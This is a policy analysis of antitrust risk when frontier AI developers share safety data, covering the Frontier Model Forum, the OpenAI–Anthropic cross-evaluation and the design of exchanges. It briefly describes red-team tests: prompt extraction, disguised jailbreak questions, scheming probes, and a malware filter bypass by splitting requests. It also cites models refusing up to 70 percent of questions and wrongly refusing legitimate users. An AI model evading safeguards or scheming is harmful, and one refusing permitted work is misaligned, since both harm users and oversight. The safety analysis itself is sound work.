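Forecasts are harder to share because they depend on plans. Suppose B tells the others that its chance of having a model that could help an untrained person carry out a biological attack is 5 percent by the end of March, 10 percent by the end of June and 70 percent by the end of September. The 60-point jump between June and September strongly suggests that B expects to finish a much more capable model in those months, even though it has not mentioned its training schedule.

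The explanation behind a forecast may be more sensitive than the number. If D estimates the same risk at 10 percent and E at 2 percent, they can find out who is wrong only by comparing assumptions. E may have assumed that it will train its next model with three times as much computing power, while D plans to use ten times as much and to release in February. Sharing the assumptions needed for a useful safety comparison would therefore reveal computing budgets and a launch date. This problem is rarely as serious with test results and incident reports, because a developer can usually remove the commercial details without losing the safety lesson.

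A developer that discloses the risk level at which it would stop training also discloses information about its future output. Suppose A tells B that it would halt training if its own risk estimate passed 5 percent, and that the estimate is now 4 percent. B learns that A may soon pause. B could press ahead to take advantage, or it could ease off because its strongest rival is about to slow down. Easing off would harm competition even if B had never promised to do so.

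Publishing a stopping level makes it less worrying, since customers and critics see it at the same time as rivals do. Anthropic, for example, has a public Responsible Scaling Policy for managing its models' risks. Fortune (2026) reported that a revision had dropped a commitment to hold back unilaterally from developing a new model in some circumstances. Anyone could read the change and criticize it. If a developer publicly withdrew such a commitment but privately assured its competitors that it would still stop at 5 percent, a plaintiff would ask why only the competitors needed to know.

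### Ranking the fields

The table is ordered from low to high concern. "Case law" in the last column means courts have dealt with the same kind of information in another industry.

| Field | Concern | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failure of a released model | Low | Customers and rivals can run the same test | Inference from cases that treat public data as safer |
| Risk estimate for a released model | Low | Concerns a product already on sale | Inference |
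| Attack technique | Low | Helps rivals protect their models but not predict prices or launches | Inference |
| Identifiers of malicious accounts | Low to medium | Helps stop abuse, but could support a joint ban | Case law (*Cement Manufacturers*) |
| Test method | Low to medium | Makes models easier to compare and may hint at new products | Partly case law (*Todd*, on comparability) |
| Design of a safeguard | Medium | Rivals can copy it, which weakens the incentive to build a better one | Inference from economic reasoning |
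| Repair or testing costs | Medium to high | Show whether a rival can cut its price or will have to raise it | Case law (*Maple Flooring* allowed average costs) |
| Usage volumes | High | Reveal sales and growth | Case law (*American Column*) |
| Names of legitimate customers | High | Show who buys from whom | Case law (*American Column*, *Container*) |
| Dated test result for an unreleased model | High | Shows how near a launch is and how good the model will be | Inference from *Todd* on future plans |
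| Forecast with training plans, computing budgets or release dates | Very high | Reveals future output and products | Case law on future plans (*Todd*); inference for computing budgets |
| Private statement of a stopping level | Very high | Tells rivals when a developer would limit its output and invites them to match it | Inference from the law on output limits |

The least certain judgment here is that a dated test result deserves more concern than a customer's name or a repair cost. A judge who followed the older cases closely might reverse that ranking, because courts know customer lists and cost data well and have little experience with capability scores. The argument for ranking test results higher is that frontier developers compete mainly by releasing better models, so the date and quality of the next release matter to them about as much as next month's price mattered to the box makers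 in *Container*. A defendant could challenge this by showing that the press usually reports its launches in advance, or that its rivals have never changed their plans after learning of a launch.

A field's sensitivity also changes over time. B's June score is highly sensitive until the model goes on sale in July, when anyone can measure its hacking ability. The customer's name remains sensitive longer, because a bank may keep the same supplier for years.

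A low-ranked field can also become a high-ranked one if someone fills it in carelessly. For example, the description of an attack may mention that it worked on "the version we are shipping in May", or include a screenshot showing the name of an unannounced product.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The largest known exchange of risk data between frontier developers runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that dates from 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The members' technical experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories:

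| Category | The Forum's examples | Likely concern |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), corrupted training data | Low |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of a cyberattack | Low to medium |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously | Low for released models, high for unreleased ones |

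The first two categories fit the ranking well, because members can describe a jailbreak or an attacker without disclosing their plans. The third fits less well, because none of the Forum's published descriptions limits it to released models, and the first line of the announcement refers to sharing "capability advances". News that an unreleased model can find software flaws by itself would be valuable to other developers' safety teams, but it would also show them that the model exists and roughly how good it is.

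The agreement also restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, preparing for incidents, designing evaluations, improving safeguards and finding weaknesses in a member's own systems. Most of the descriptions limit the use to safety or security. Under these terms, a product manager at one member would not be allowed to use another member's report to choose a launch date. In the turkey litigation, the buyers lost partly because they had no evidence of how processors had used the data, so a rule that members follow in practice would help them in court.

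Limits on use can't make people forget what they have read, though. B's head of safety, after learning that C's next model is strong at hacking, may also attend the meeting that decides when B will launch. One of the nine permitted uses allows a more direct connection. It covers internal policies and governance frameworks on safety and security, and developers normally set their conditions for releasing a model in such a framework. A member that tightened those conditions after reading a rival's report might be acting well within the agreement. That would still be a unilateral decision, unless the members had come to expect it of each other.

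Members seem to have shared mostly information from the lower half of the ranking so far. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The protocols probably belong with safeguard designs, which are of medium concern. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. If all six members adopted the guidance, a biologist whose question one model refused might find that the others refused it too. A court would probably treat such guidance as a product standard, but its effect on customers would be easier to show than that of a shared jailbreak.

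These conclusions depend on the Forum's own account. It reports concrete safety improvements at member companies and says its legal and technical systems ensure antitrust compliance, but it doesn't say how many reports there have been or give an example of information it kept out. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of how the exchange works were public. The Forum has since published the list of permitted uses, but outsiders still can't check whether members have exchanged results for unreleased models.

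The exchange began as members-only, but the Forum said in February 2026 that it planned a pilot with other frontier developers. In June its executive director, Meserole (2026), still named the same six members to a congressional subcommittee. Opening the exchange to others would weaken the argument that it excludes rivals. It would also mean that developers with a larger share of the market receive each other's data, which would make it more important to define the third category.

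### The OpenAI–Anthropic evaluation exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on August 27. Nearly everything they shared belongs near the top of the table, where antitrust concern is lowest.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

- *Instruction hierarchy.* Testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to make the model reveal it.
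- *Jailbreaking.* In one test, they put 60 forbidden questions to each model in roughly 20 disguised versions each.
- *Hallucination.* They checked how often a model stated something false rather than declining to answer.
- *Scheming.* They looked for deceptive behavior in situations built to provoke it.

Anthropic tested, among other things, whether OpenAI's models would cooperate with people trying to misuse them and how the models behaved in whistleblowing scenarios.

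Some of the findings were of obvious commercial interest. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in the hallucination tests, and OpenAI said these refusals limited the models' usefulness. They were also more vulnerable than OpenAI's o3 to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. But a competitor could have discovered these weaknesses without Anthropic's help, because both Claude models were on sale.

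The one exception was that each company relaxed some safeguards outside the model being tested, such as filters, so that they would not interfere with the other's tests. An ordinary customer could not have repeated those tests exactly. The results may have shown each company how far the other relied on filters rather than on training the model. That knowledge is useful for engineering but helps little in predicting a price or a launch.

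#### What the companies knew before the public did

Besides its own tests, OpenAI's report discussed what OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's findings and compared them with its own research priorities. The companies must therefore have exchanged at least some results before publication. In the meantime, they had information that customers lacked, which is one of the danger signs in *Todd*, but the information concerned products already on the market.

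The exercise could have been much more sensitive if it had included GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, around the time of the exercise and before the companies published their results. The only OpenAI models in OpenAI's comparison were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. If OpenAI had given Anthropic dated test results for GPT-5 in June or July, Anthropic could have estimated the launch date and adjusted its own plans. Fortune later wrote that the two companies had tested each other's models before release. If that were true, the exercise would belong much lower in the table, but OpenAI's report describes the models as publicly released.

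Felstead suggests that the companies may have tested only released models for fear of antitrust scrutiny, and expects deeper work with unreleased models to face more legal uncertainty. Commercial caution would explain the choice equally well. At about the same time, Anthropic barred OpenAI's access to its technology over an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had violated Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. That complaint gave Anthropic a commercial reason not to share an unreleased model with OpenAI. The dispute would also help both companies in court, because it suggests that they were still competing hard while they cooperated on tests.

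#### What publication changed

Each company published a detailed report, so customers could use the results to choose between models, whereas Agri Stats had kept its reports from meat buyers. VentureBeat described helping customers choose as one purpose of the exercise. It reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

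The published scores were also a poor basis for coordination. OpenAI warned that it had not aimed for exact comparisons, because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. Its automatic grader also marked some safe answers as failures, more often for the Claude models than for its own. These errors would have made it hard for the two companies to agree on a common failure rate, even if they had wanted to.

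### Exchanges begun or planned in 2026

By April 2026 the Forum's members were sharing information about a threat to their business as well as to safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can be a cheap way for a developer to catch up. The three companies wanted to stop Chinese competitors from doing this in violation of their terms of service.

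Much of this information probably consists of account details and patterns of requests, which would normally put it in the low to medium range. But the comparison with the cement makers is weaker here, because they were catching customers who abused a contract, while these developers are trying to stop other developers from competing with copied capabilities. A company that receives a warning and decides by itself whether to close an account can defend the exchange as protection against misuse. If the three agree to close the same accounts, a developer that denies the accusation could call the agreement a joint refusal to deal. Mistakes would also be more sensitive than in the malware example. A legitimate business that sends millions of requests may look like a distiller, and a warning about it would give the other developers a large customer's name and usage.

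In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Participants would share threat intelligence about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, so most of it should rank low in competitive sensitivity as long as participants leave out information about customers and unreleased products.

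The most ambitious plan is for a standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that it was working on one with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they had modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three developers, however, were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

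According to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, the body would write voluntary safety and security standards, support outside testing of models before deployment, standardize how companies report safety incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. The companies were still discussing whether the body should test models itself.

Two of these functions could involve highly sensitive fields. Whoever drafts a standard incident form will have to decide whether to include fields for customers' names, the number of users affected and the cost of repairs. If the form includes them, each developer will have to disclose information that it could have left out of a voluntary report.

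Testing before deployment raises a larger problem, because almost every result would concern an unreleased model and would arrive shortly before a launch. If the body ran the tests itself, an organization founded by three competitors would have a record of which models were nearly ready and how capable they were. This would do little harm if only the testers saw the results, but if representatives of the three companies could see them too, A, B and C could follow each other's progress toward release while D, E and the customers could not.

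## Testing whether a safety benefit counts as a justification

If a customer proves that the exchange between A, B and C delayed better models, the rule of reason requires the developers to justify the exchange. They will want to argue that it made AI safer. Whether a court accepts this depends on how the exchange improved safety. Courts accept that rivals can cooperate to make better products, but they don't accept that rivals may compete less because competition is dangerous.

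### The engineers' safety defense

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked for clients on projects such as bridges and factories. Until a client had chosen an engineer, the society's code of ethics forbade members to give the client price information that would allow a comparison. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw.

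The society defended the ban as a safety measure. It argued that an economical structure takes more work to design than a wasteful one, so engineers who won jobs with very low bids would be tempted to skimp on the design. Clients who always hired the lowest bidder would end up with dangerous buildings. The trial judge made no findings on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that he did not need to. It held that the rule of reason does not allow every reasonable argument for an agreement. A court asks only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The ban could prevent cut-price work only by keeping fees up, so the society's defense confirmed the harm to competition. The Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

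The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so such an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Congress had assumed that competition improves safety as well as price, and judges may not revisit that assumption even if it is sometimes wrong. An industry that disagrees has to ask Congress for an exemption. Because the Court's reasoning was about who may decide to limit competition, it would still apply if AI developers argued that a catastrophe caused by AI might be far worse than a collapsed bridge.

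An engineer acting alone could refuse to discuss price until he understood the job, just as developer A may decide on its own to hold back a model for as long as it likes. The Court also noted that lower courts had upheld some safety-related limits on marketing. Those limits had no anticompetitive effect, and sellers used them mainly to protect the public from harm or themselves from liability.

### Dentists and college athletes

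The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) concerned a group of dentists who had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers. The insurers wanted the x-rays so they could check whether expensive treatment was necessary. The group had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists in one area and about two thirds of the dentists in another. The group said that insurers who relied on x-rays might refuse necessary care. The FTC found no evidence of this, but it did have a speech in which one of the group's founders said, "The name of the game is money."

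The Court ruled unanimously for the FTC. The dentists had jointly withheld a service that their customers wanted, and the FTC did not have to prove that prices had risen. The Court compared their defense to the engineers' because both assumed that customers would make dangerous choices if they got what they asked for. If A to E agreed to withhold their safeguard failure rates from hospitals because hospitals might misread the rates, they would be making the dentists' argument.

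Another group of dentists did better in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). Their association restricted three kinds of advertising, according to the Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory for Dentists in Supreme Court Has Limited Significance*: across-the-board discounts, vague price claims such as "low prices", and claims about quality, such as promises of gentle care. The FTC condemned the restrictions after a brief analysis, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they needed closer examination. Because patients have trouble judging dental work or checking a dentist's claims, limits on misleading advertising might help them choose and so improve competition. The Court did not decide whether the restrictions had this effect. It sent the case back to an appeals court, which ruled that the FTC had not proved its case.

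Buyers of AI models have a similar problem, since few can test how a model responds to hundreds of attacks. Developers could cite *California Dental* in support of a common format for publishing failure rates. The decision gives less support to a private exchange, because buyers would not see the data.

In *Alston*, the NCAA asked for lenient treatment partly because its member schools pursue an important social aim, higher education. The Court refused, relying on *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. Better pay might have improved their clients' defense, but the Court held that the boycott was illegal per se and that its social justification did not make it "any less unlawful".

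### How the current agencies treat social aims

The agencies have applied the same rule to climate policy. Texas and twelve other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three asset managers with large stakes in competing coal companies. The states allege that the three agreed to press those companies to produce less coal, partly to meet climate commitments, and that energy prices rose as a result. The FTC and Department of Justice supported the states in their *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025), filed on May 22. They wrote that cutting carbon emissions was no defense, just as lower emissions would be no defense for airlines that fixed prices and flew less.

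The agencies also rejected the argument that rising coal production ruled out harm. They said output should be compared with what companies would have produced without the agreement. By that reasoning, AI developers could not defend a coordinated delay by showing that models kept improving. If they released 10 major models last year and 12 this year, but would have released 16 this year without the agreement, it reduced this year's output by 4.

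A safety aim is not suspicious by itself. The agencies objected to an alleged plan to reduce coal output, and they said investors could still discuss good governance and reporting practices with companies. An exchange of attack reports that limits no developer's releases is much closer to those discussions than to the alleged plan.

In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas largely refused to dismiss the suit. The judge had to assume at that stage that the states' allegations were true, and he called whether they had plausibly alleged an agreement "a close call". The asset managers' shared moral commitment to fighting climate change helped persuade him because it gave them a motive to conspire. So did the allegation that they had agreed to make the coal companies disclose their future output. A plaintiff could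 similarly argue that a shared belief in the dangers of AI gave developers a motive to slow down together. But the judge also held that signing a public climate initiative is not direct evidence of a promise to the other signatories, which would help developers that sign a public safety pledge.

It is unclear how far the agencies' position on coal predicts their attitude to AI safety. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson attacked "climate change scaremongering", and he may have more sympathy for work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the legal principle predates this administration's climate politics. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated carmakers that had reached an understanding with California on emissions. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC and DOJ Weigh In on the Applicability of Antitrust Laws* (2025) recounts that the head of the department's Antitrust Division wrote at the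 time that "even laudable ends do not justify collusive means". The department closed the investigation without bringing a case. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that the law does not prohibit efforts to improve safety "under the right circumstances", but that these efforts need not come at the expense of competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes his remark and applies it to AI.

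### Two safety arguments that sound alike

Developers can defend an exchange of risk data with two arguments that are easy to confuse:

- *Competition is dangerous.* "The race forces all of us to release models before they are safe. When we know how far our rivals have got, we can afford to slow down."
- *Sharing improves the product.* "B's report showed us a gap in our safeguards. We closed it, and our customers got a better model."

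A court can tell them apart by asking whether the benefit would remain if every developer kept competing as hard as before. The gap in the safeguards stays closed however fast the developers release models. The benefit of slower releases disappears as soon as the developers speed up again, so those who rely on it are in the same position as the engineers.

Much of the public case for cooperation on AI safety rests on an argument that courts reject. Felstead argues for collaboration mainly because of the danger of a "race to the bottom", in which companies neglect safety to win market share. This is a serious reason for Congress to act, but developers who used it to defend an exchange in court would in effect admit that the exchange was meant to weaken competition. In *Buist*, the plaintiffs already cite executives' statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Developers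 would make their defense harder if they stated in an exchange's founding document that its purpose was to relieve that pressure.

Felstead also makes the kind of argument courts can accept. He quotes the European Union's rules on joint research, under which consumers are expected to gain from improved products and quicker launches when partners contribute complementary skills. Two developers with different testing methods fit that description well.

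### The product argument, premise by premise

A full version of the argument that sharing improves the product has four premises:

1. The exchange gives developers safety information that they would otherwise lack or get much later.
2. They use it to make their models safer, or customers use it to choose between models.
3. Customers value the result.
4. The benefit does not depend on the developers competing less.

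The best proof of the first premise is a log of what each developer learned. Suppose A received 50 attack reports in a year. It already knew about 30 of the attacks, and another 12 did not work on its models, so it learned something it could use from 8 reports. Those 8 may be enough if one of them concerned help with a biological weapon. The strongest objection is that A would soon have learned about the attacks anyway, from its own testers or from published research. To answer it, A needs dates showing how long it took to discover similar attacks by itself.

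For the second premise, A has to show that it used the reports and that they made its model safer. Suppose the attacks that other developers reported succeeded against A's model in 12 percent of attempts before A's repairs and in 3 percent afterward. Over the same period, the success rate of similar attacks that nobody reported fell from 12 to 9 percent because the model had improved in general. The reports therefore account for about 6 points of the 9-point drop. A plaintiff could object that A achieved this by making the model refuse more questions, including legitimate ones. A biologist who can no longer get help with ordinary work has a worse product, so A would also need figures on wrongful refusals.

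If developers claim that the data helps customers compare models, customers must be able to see the data. The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise meets this condition because both companies published their results, but a members-only exchange does not.

#### Harms to people who are not customers

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because the worst harms from AI, such as those from a biological attack, would fall mainly on people who did not buy the model. Developers can still prove that some customers care about safety. Banks and hospitals, for instance, may demand test results before they sign a contract, and sales records may show that a developer lost business after a security failure.

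Suppose the exchange prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, $2 million of it to customers and $48 million to everyone else, but costs customers $5 million a year because better models arrive later. Society gains a net $45 million, but customers lose a net $3 million. A court that considers only the market for AI models would count the $3 million loss and ignore the $48 million benefit to everyone else.

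The Supreme Court's decisions offer little support for counting safety benefits to people who are not customers. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Court held that an anticompetitive merger is unlawful even if it benefits society overall. In *Alston*, it did not decide whether benefits in one market can excuse harm in another. Even if they can, that rule might not cover benefits to people who have bought nothing, because those people are not in any market.

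Developers can argue that part of the public benefit is also a benefit to customers. A company that builds a medical service on A's model may be sued if the model harms a patient, so it will pay for better safeguards even though the patient never dealt with A. Customers would also suffer if a disaster forced A to shut down its service. These arguments work well for fraud, data theft and bad medical advice. They are much weaker for a catastrophe, where the harm to outsiders would be many times the harm to customers. This is the main reason an exchange could be good policy and still fail in court.

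#### Benefits that survive competition

The fourth premise requires evidence that the developers still competed after the exchange began. Useful evidence would include launch plans that contain no reference to rivals' test results, and safety budgets that did not shrink after the exchange began. The main objection is the loss of incentive described earlier. It is easier to answer if developers share only warnings about attacks and not the safeguards they build in response.

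Incident data is probably the easiest to defend on all four premises, because a developer can record when it received a warning, what it changed and how many attacks it then stopped. Test results for released models are the next easiest. Risk estimates are the hardest, because a developer would have to show that a more accurate forecast led to a better product.

### When courts accept joint safety standards

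Developers may want to use the data to write common safety standards. *Allied Tube*, the electrical code case mentioned earlier, shows how commercial interests can distort such a standard. A private association published a model code that many states and cities adopted as law. The code approved steel pipes for electrical wiring, and a maker of plastic pipes proposed that it approve its product too. An expert panel supported the proposal, but it also needed a majority at the association's annual meeting. The steel industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390.

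The Court upheld the plastic pipe maker's claim against the largest steel pipe producer. It said that agreeing on a product standard implicitly means agreeing not to make or buy certain products, so a biased process can shut out a competitor.

Courts also consider how much pressure a program puts on companies to comply. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld a program that let manufacturers put an industry logo on equipment that met its quality standards. Manufacturers could still sell equipment without the logo, and customers could still buy it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas companies allegedly refused to supply gas for burners that their association had not approved. The Supreme Court let the excluded manufacturer sue on the theory that this was a per se illegal boycott. In the BlackRock case, the asset managers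 compared the climate initiatives to the logo program. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas distinguished the two, finding that the initiatives sought commitments from members and threatened a whole industry, whereas the logo program dealt only with products that fell short of a quality standard.

Suppose the five developers create a safety label for models, and independent experts set the test. If E fails the test but can still sell its model without the label, courts would probably accept the arrangement. They would be much less tolerant if A, B and C outvoted the experts to keep out a cheaper safeguard that E had invented, or if all the cloud companies agreed to refuse unlabeled models. If the experts need failure rates from every developer to set a sensible test, the developers can also defend sharing those rates as necessary for the standard, but they could not use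 that defense for sharing launch dates.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* considers a professional code of ethics that would forbid AI engineers to build unsafe systems. It makes an arguable case that courts should apply the rule of reason to such a code if three conditions hold: a professional body issues it, it does not directly affect prices or output, and it corrects a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work. The paper does not predict that the code would survive that review. *California Dental* supports the condition about market failure, but the condition about output is a serious obstacle because a ban on building certain models limits output if customers want those models. AI engineers also have no body comparable to the American Medical Association, and a court might see a code written by five developers as an agreement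 between companies.

Brookings is more optimistic, calling it "doable" to structure safety cooperation so that it does not affect prices, output or competitive intensity. It also wants government oversight of the standards. One of its models is the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers. The Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding in 1978, but the example is still useful because the Court left the society's other ethical rules alone. Brookings's argument is weaker where it reads *Gypsum* as support for judging cooperation for the public benefit under the rule of reason. The passage it quotes concerns the danger of criminal penalties for borderline business conduct and does not make public benefit a defense.

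### Could developers get the same benefit with less sharing?

At the third step, the plaintiff must offer a substantially less restrictive alternative. In *O'Bannon v. NCAA* (2015), a federal appeals court explained that the alternative must be "virtually as effective" and must not cost significantly more. That court hears appeals from Northern California, where *Buist* is pending, so the standard would apply to many suits against AI developers.

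Suppose A, B and C share attack descriptions, dated test scores for unreleased models, and the names of affected customers, and that the exchange prevents 100 serious cases of misuse a year. A plaintiff might propose any of these alternatives:

| Alternative | Misuse prevented | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day attack descriptions, without scores or customer names | 98 cases | Plaintiff wins: nearly as effective and much less restrictive |
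| Public warnings, issued only after everyone has fixed the flaw | 60 cases | Developers win: too much safety lost |
| Quarterly averages | 5 cases | Developers win: too much safety lost |
| The same exchange, with one fewer recipient at each company | 100 cases | Developers win: hardly less restrictive |

A real court would not have such exact figures, and no court has decided whether a loss of 2, 5 or 10 percent is too much. In the first row, the plaintiff wins because the scores and names add almost nothing to safety. The court might then issue an injunction against only that part of the exchange. In *Professional Engineers*, the courts likewise let the society apply for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

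Whether developers could get the same safety benefit without sharing depends on the data. For test results on released models, the obvious alternative is for each developer to buy access to the others' models and run its own tests. Developers could object that this duplicates work and that ordinary customers can't have the filters outside the model switched off, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other.

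Sharing incident data is easier to defend because the benefit depends partly on speed. If malware writers move to a new developer within two days, a warning that arrives after a month is much less effective. The developers would still need a reason to share any data beyond descriptions of the attack and the malicious accounts.

If developers exchange risk estimates, a plaintiff could suggest that an independent expert instead collect the forecasts, question each developer privately and report only where their reasoning differs. The developers might reply that they can't check a rival's forecast without seeing the plans behind it. That reply would help them at this step, but it would also confirm how competitively sensitive the exchange is.

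## Designing an exchange that limits the antitrust risk

A plaintiff can argue at the third step of the rule of reason that the developers could have shared less. The best defense is an exchange that shares only what it needs to. Old, aggregated data carries the least legal risk, but a warning about a new attack is useful only if the details reach the right engineers within hours. An exchange should therefore have separate channels for urgent technical warnings and periodic statistics, because one set of rules cannot serve both.

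### Separate channels for warnings and statistics

In explaining the Agri Stats settlement, the Justice Department named five hallmarks of an anticompetitive exchange: the information is competitively sensitive, detailed, recent, reliable and available to only one side of the market. An urgent warning has the last four, because it is detailed and recent, reliable if someone has checked it, and hidden from customers until developers have fixed the flaw. Its legal defense therefore depends almost entirely on leaving out competitively sensitive information. Statistics can cover slightly more sensitive subjects because developers have time to combine the figures and publish them.

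| | Urgent warnings | Periodic statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Attack method, signs of the attack, malicious accounts | Incident counts and test results for released models |
| Timing | Within hours | Quarterly, after a delay |
| Detail | One specific attack or failure | Totals and averages |
| Recipients | Named engineers | Members, customers and the public |
| Left out | Legitimate customers, costs, usage, launch plans | Any figure that exposes a single developer |

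Suppose B's engineers discover at 9 a.m. that users can get malware past a filter by splitting requests across conversations. By 10 a.m. they have filled in a form that the members' lawyers approved months earlier. The exchange's duty officer checks it for banned details, and by 11 a.m. the engineers on call at A, C, D and E have it. No lawyer has to approve the warning, but one reads the log the next working day. If C's engineers have questions, they ask them in a recorded chat that covers only this attack and closes when everyone has fixed the flaw. Months later, the exchange includes the incident as one case in a quarterly total.

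The exchange needs to define "urgent" because members may be tempted to call everything urgent. A workable definition would cover an attack or failure that could cause serious harm before the next quarterly report and that other developers can do something about, but not a forecast about next year's models.

The department, which was discussing meat processors, also wrote that the risk from recent or detailed information is a matter of degree and depends on the case. By that reasoning, speed alone does not make a channel unlawful.

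### Step 1: Write down the purpose

A court will ask what the exchange is for, so the members should put its purpose in writing. They can then judge every later request to share more against that purpose. The purpose should be narrow, such as helping members detect and fix attacks on released models. The same document should state that each member decides alone when to release a model, what to charge and which users to ban. These limits do little harm to safety, although a narrow purpose will exclude some useful subjects, such as forecasts.

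A well-worded statement of purpose won't help if the staff see the purpose differently. In its complaint against Agri Stats, published in the Federal Register, the government quoted an employee who said that "you cannot produce your way to the top" was a common saying at the company. The government used the remark to argue that the company's reports were meant to raise profits across the industry. A safety exchange would suffer similar damage if its manager wrote in an email that nobody gains by releasing first.

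### Step 2: Remove sensitive fields

A fixed form keeps out information that would help rivals predict each other's prices or launches. It should have no space for the fields ranked earlier as highly sensitive, such as launch dates and customers' names. For the 41 accounts that wrote malware, the form would include the technique, how others can recognize it, and the accounts' identifiers. It would leave out the share of business accounts they represented and the cost of the repair. Someone also has to check free text and screenshots, because such details easily slip into them.

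The Agri Stats settlement is a useful precedent because the government accepted the sharing of detailed technical data without the fields most closely tied to output. The settlement limits company-level data but makes an exception for anonymized individual records of what processors feed their animals. Many of these reports must omit the animals' ages, weights and death rates, which could help a rival estimate future supply. The feed data must also be 45 days old on average, so the precedent supports detailed sharing better than fast sharing.

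This design loses the most safety value with unreleased models. If D finds that its next model can help design a toxin, the form has no place for that result. D could send the others its test method and suggest that they run it, without saying which model had failed. With only five members, they might still guess which one it was.

### Step 3: Choose who receives the data

Information about a rival does the most harm when it reaches people who set prices or plan launches. Warnings should therefore go only to engineers who repair safeguards, a group that lawyers often call a clean team. Six engineers per company would be enough to staff three eight-hour shifts, each with one engineer and a deputy.

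The drawback is that whoever approves a launch may know less about a danger than the engineers. The engineers can reduce the problem by reporting their own findings, for example that their model fails against a new attack and needs a week of repairs. They don't have to say who discovered the attack or how a rival's model performed. At a small developer such as E, the same person may run both safety and product planning, so it might need an outside contractor to receive the warnings.

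Recipients also change jobs. Under its settlement, Agri Stats has to prevent processors' former employees from opening their old employers' reports. It must also prevent its own staff from taking other companies' data to a new job at a processor. AI developers often hire from each other, so an exchange should close a recipient's account on the day they resign.

### Step 4: Appoint an independent manager

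An outside manager reduces direct contact between rivals and can remove sensitive details before competitors see the data. The manager must not tell members what the others plan to do, because that could make it the hub of a conspiracy.

The exchange's manager should not sell business advice to members. The government alleged that individual Agri Stats employees often advised several competing processors at the same time. An executive at the pork producer Smithfield summarized the advice as "Just raise your price." A manager paid a fixed fee, with no other business from the members, would have less reason to give such advice.

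The manager's contract should also ban any other use of the raw data. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, a paper by the think tank American Action Forum on the agencies' 2026 inquiry, notes that it is still unclear how far intermediaries may use companies' data for their own commercial purposes.

A manager adds a step to every warning, so the exchange has to pay for staff on call at night. A larger safety risk is that one organization will hold descriptions of unrepaired flaws in every leading model, which makes it an attractive target for hackers. Deleting working attack instructions once every member has confirmed a repair would limit the damage from a break-in.

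### Step 5: Set the age and level of aggregation

These limits apply to the statistics and keep rivals from tracking each other's current plans. They also delay the statistics, which can still show whether a type of attack is becoming more common but arrive too late to help stop one.

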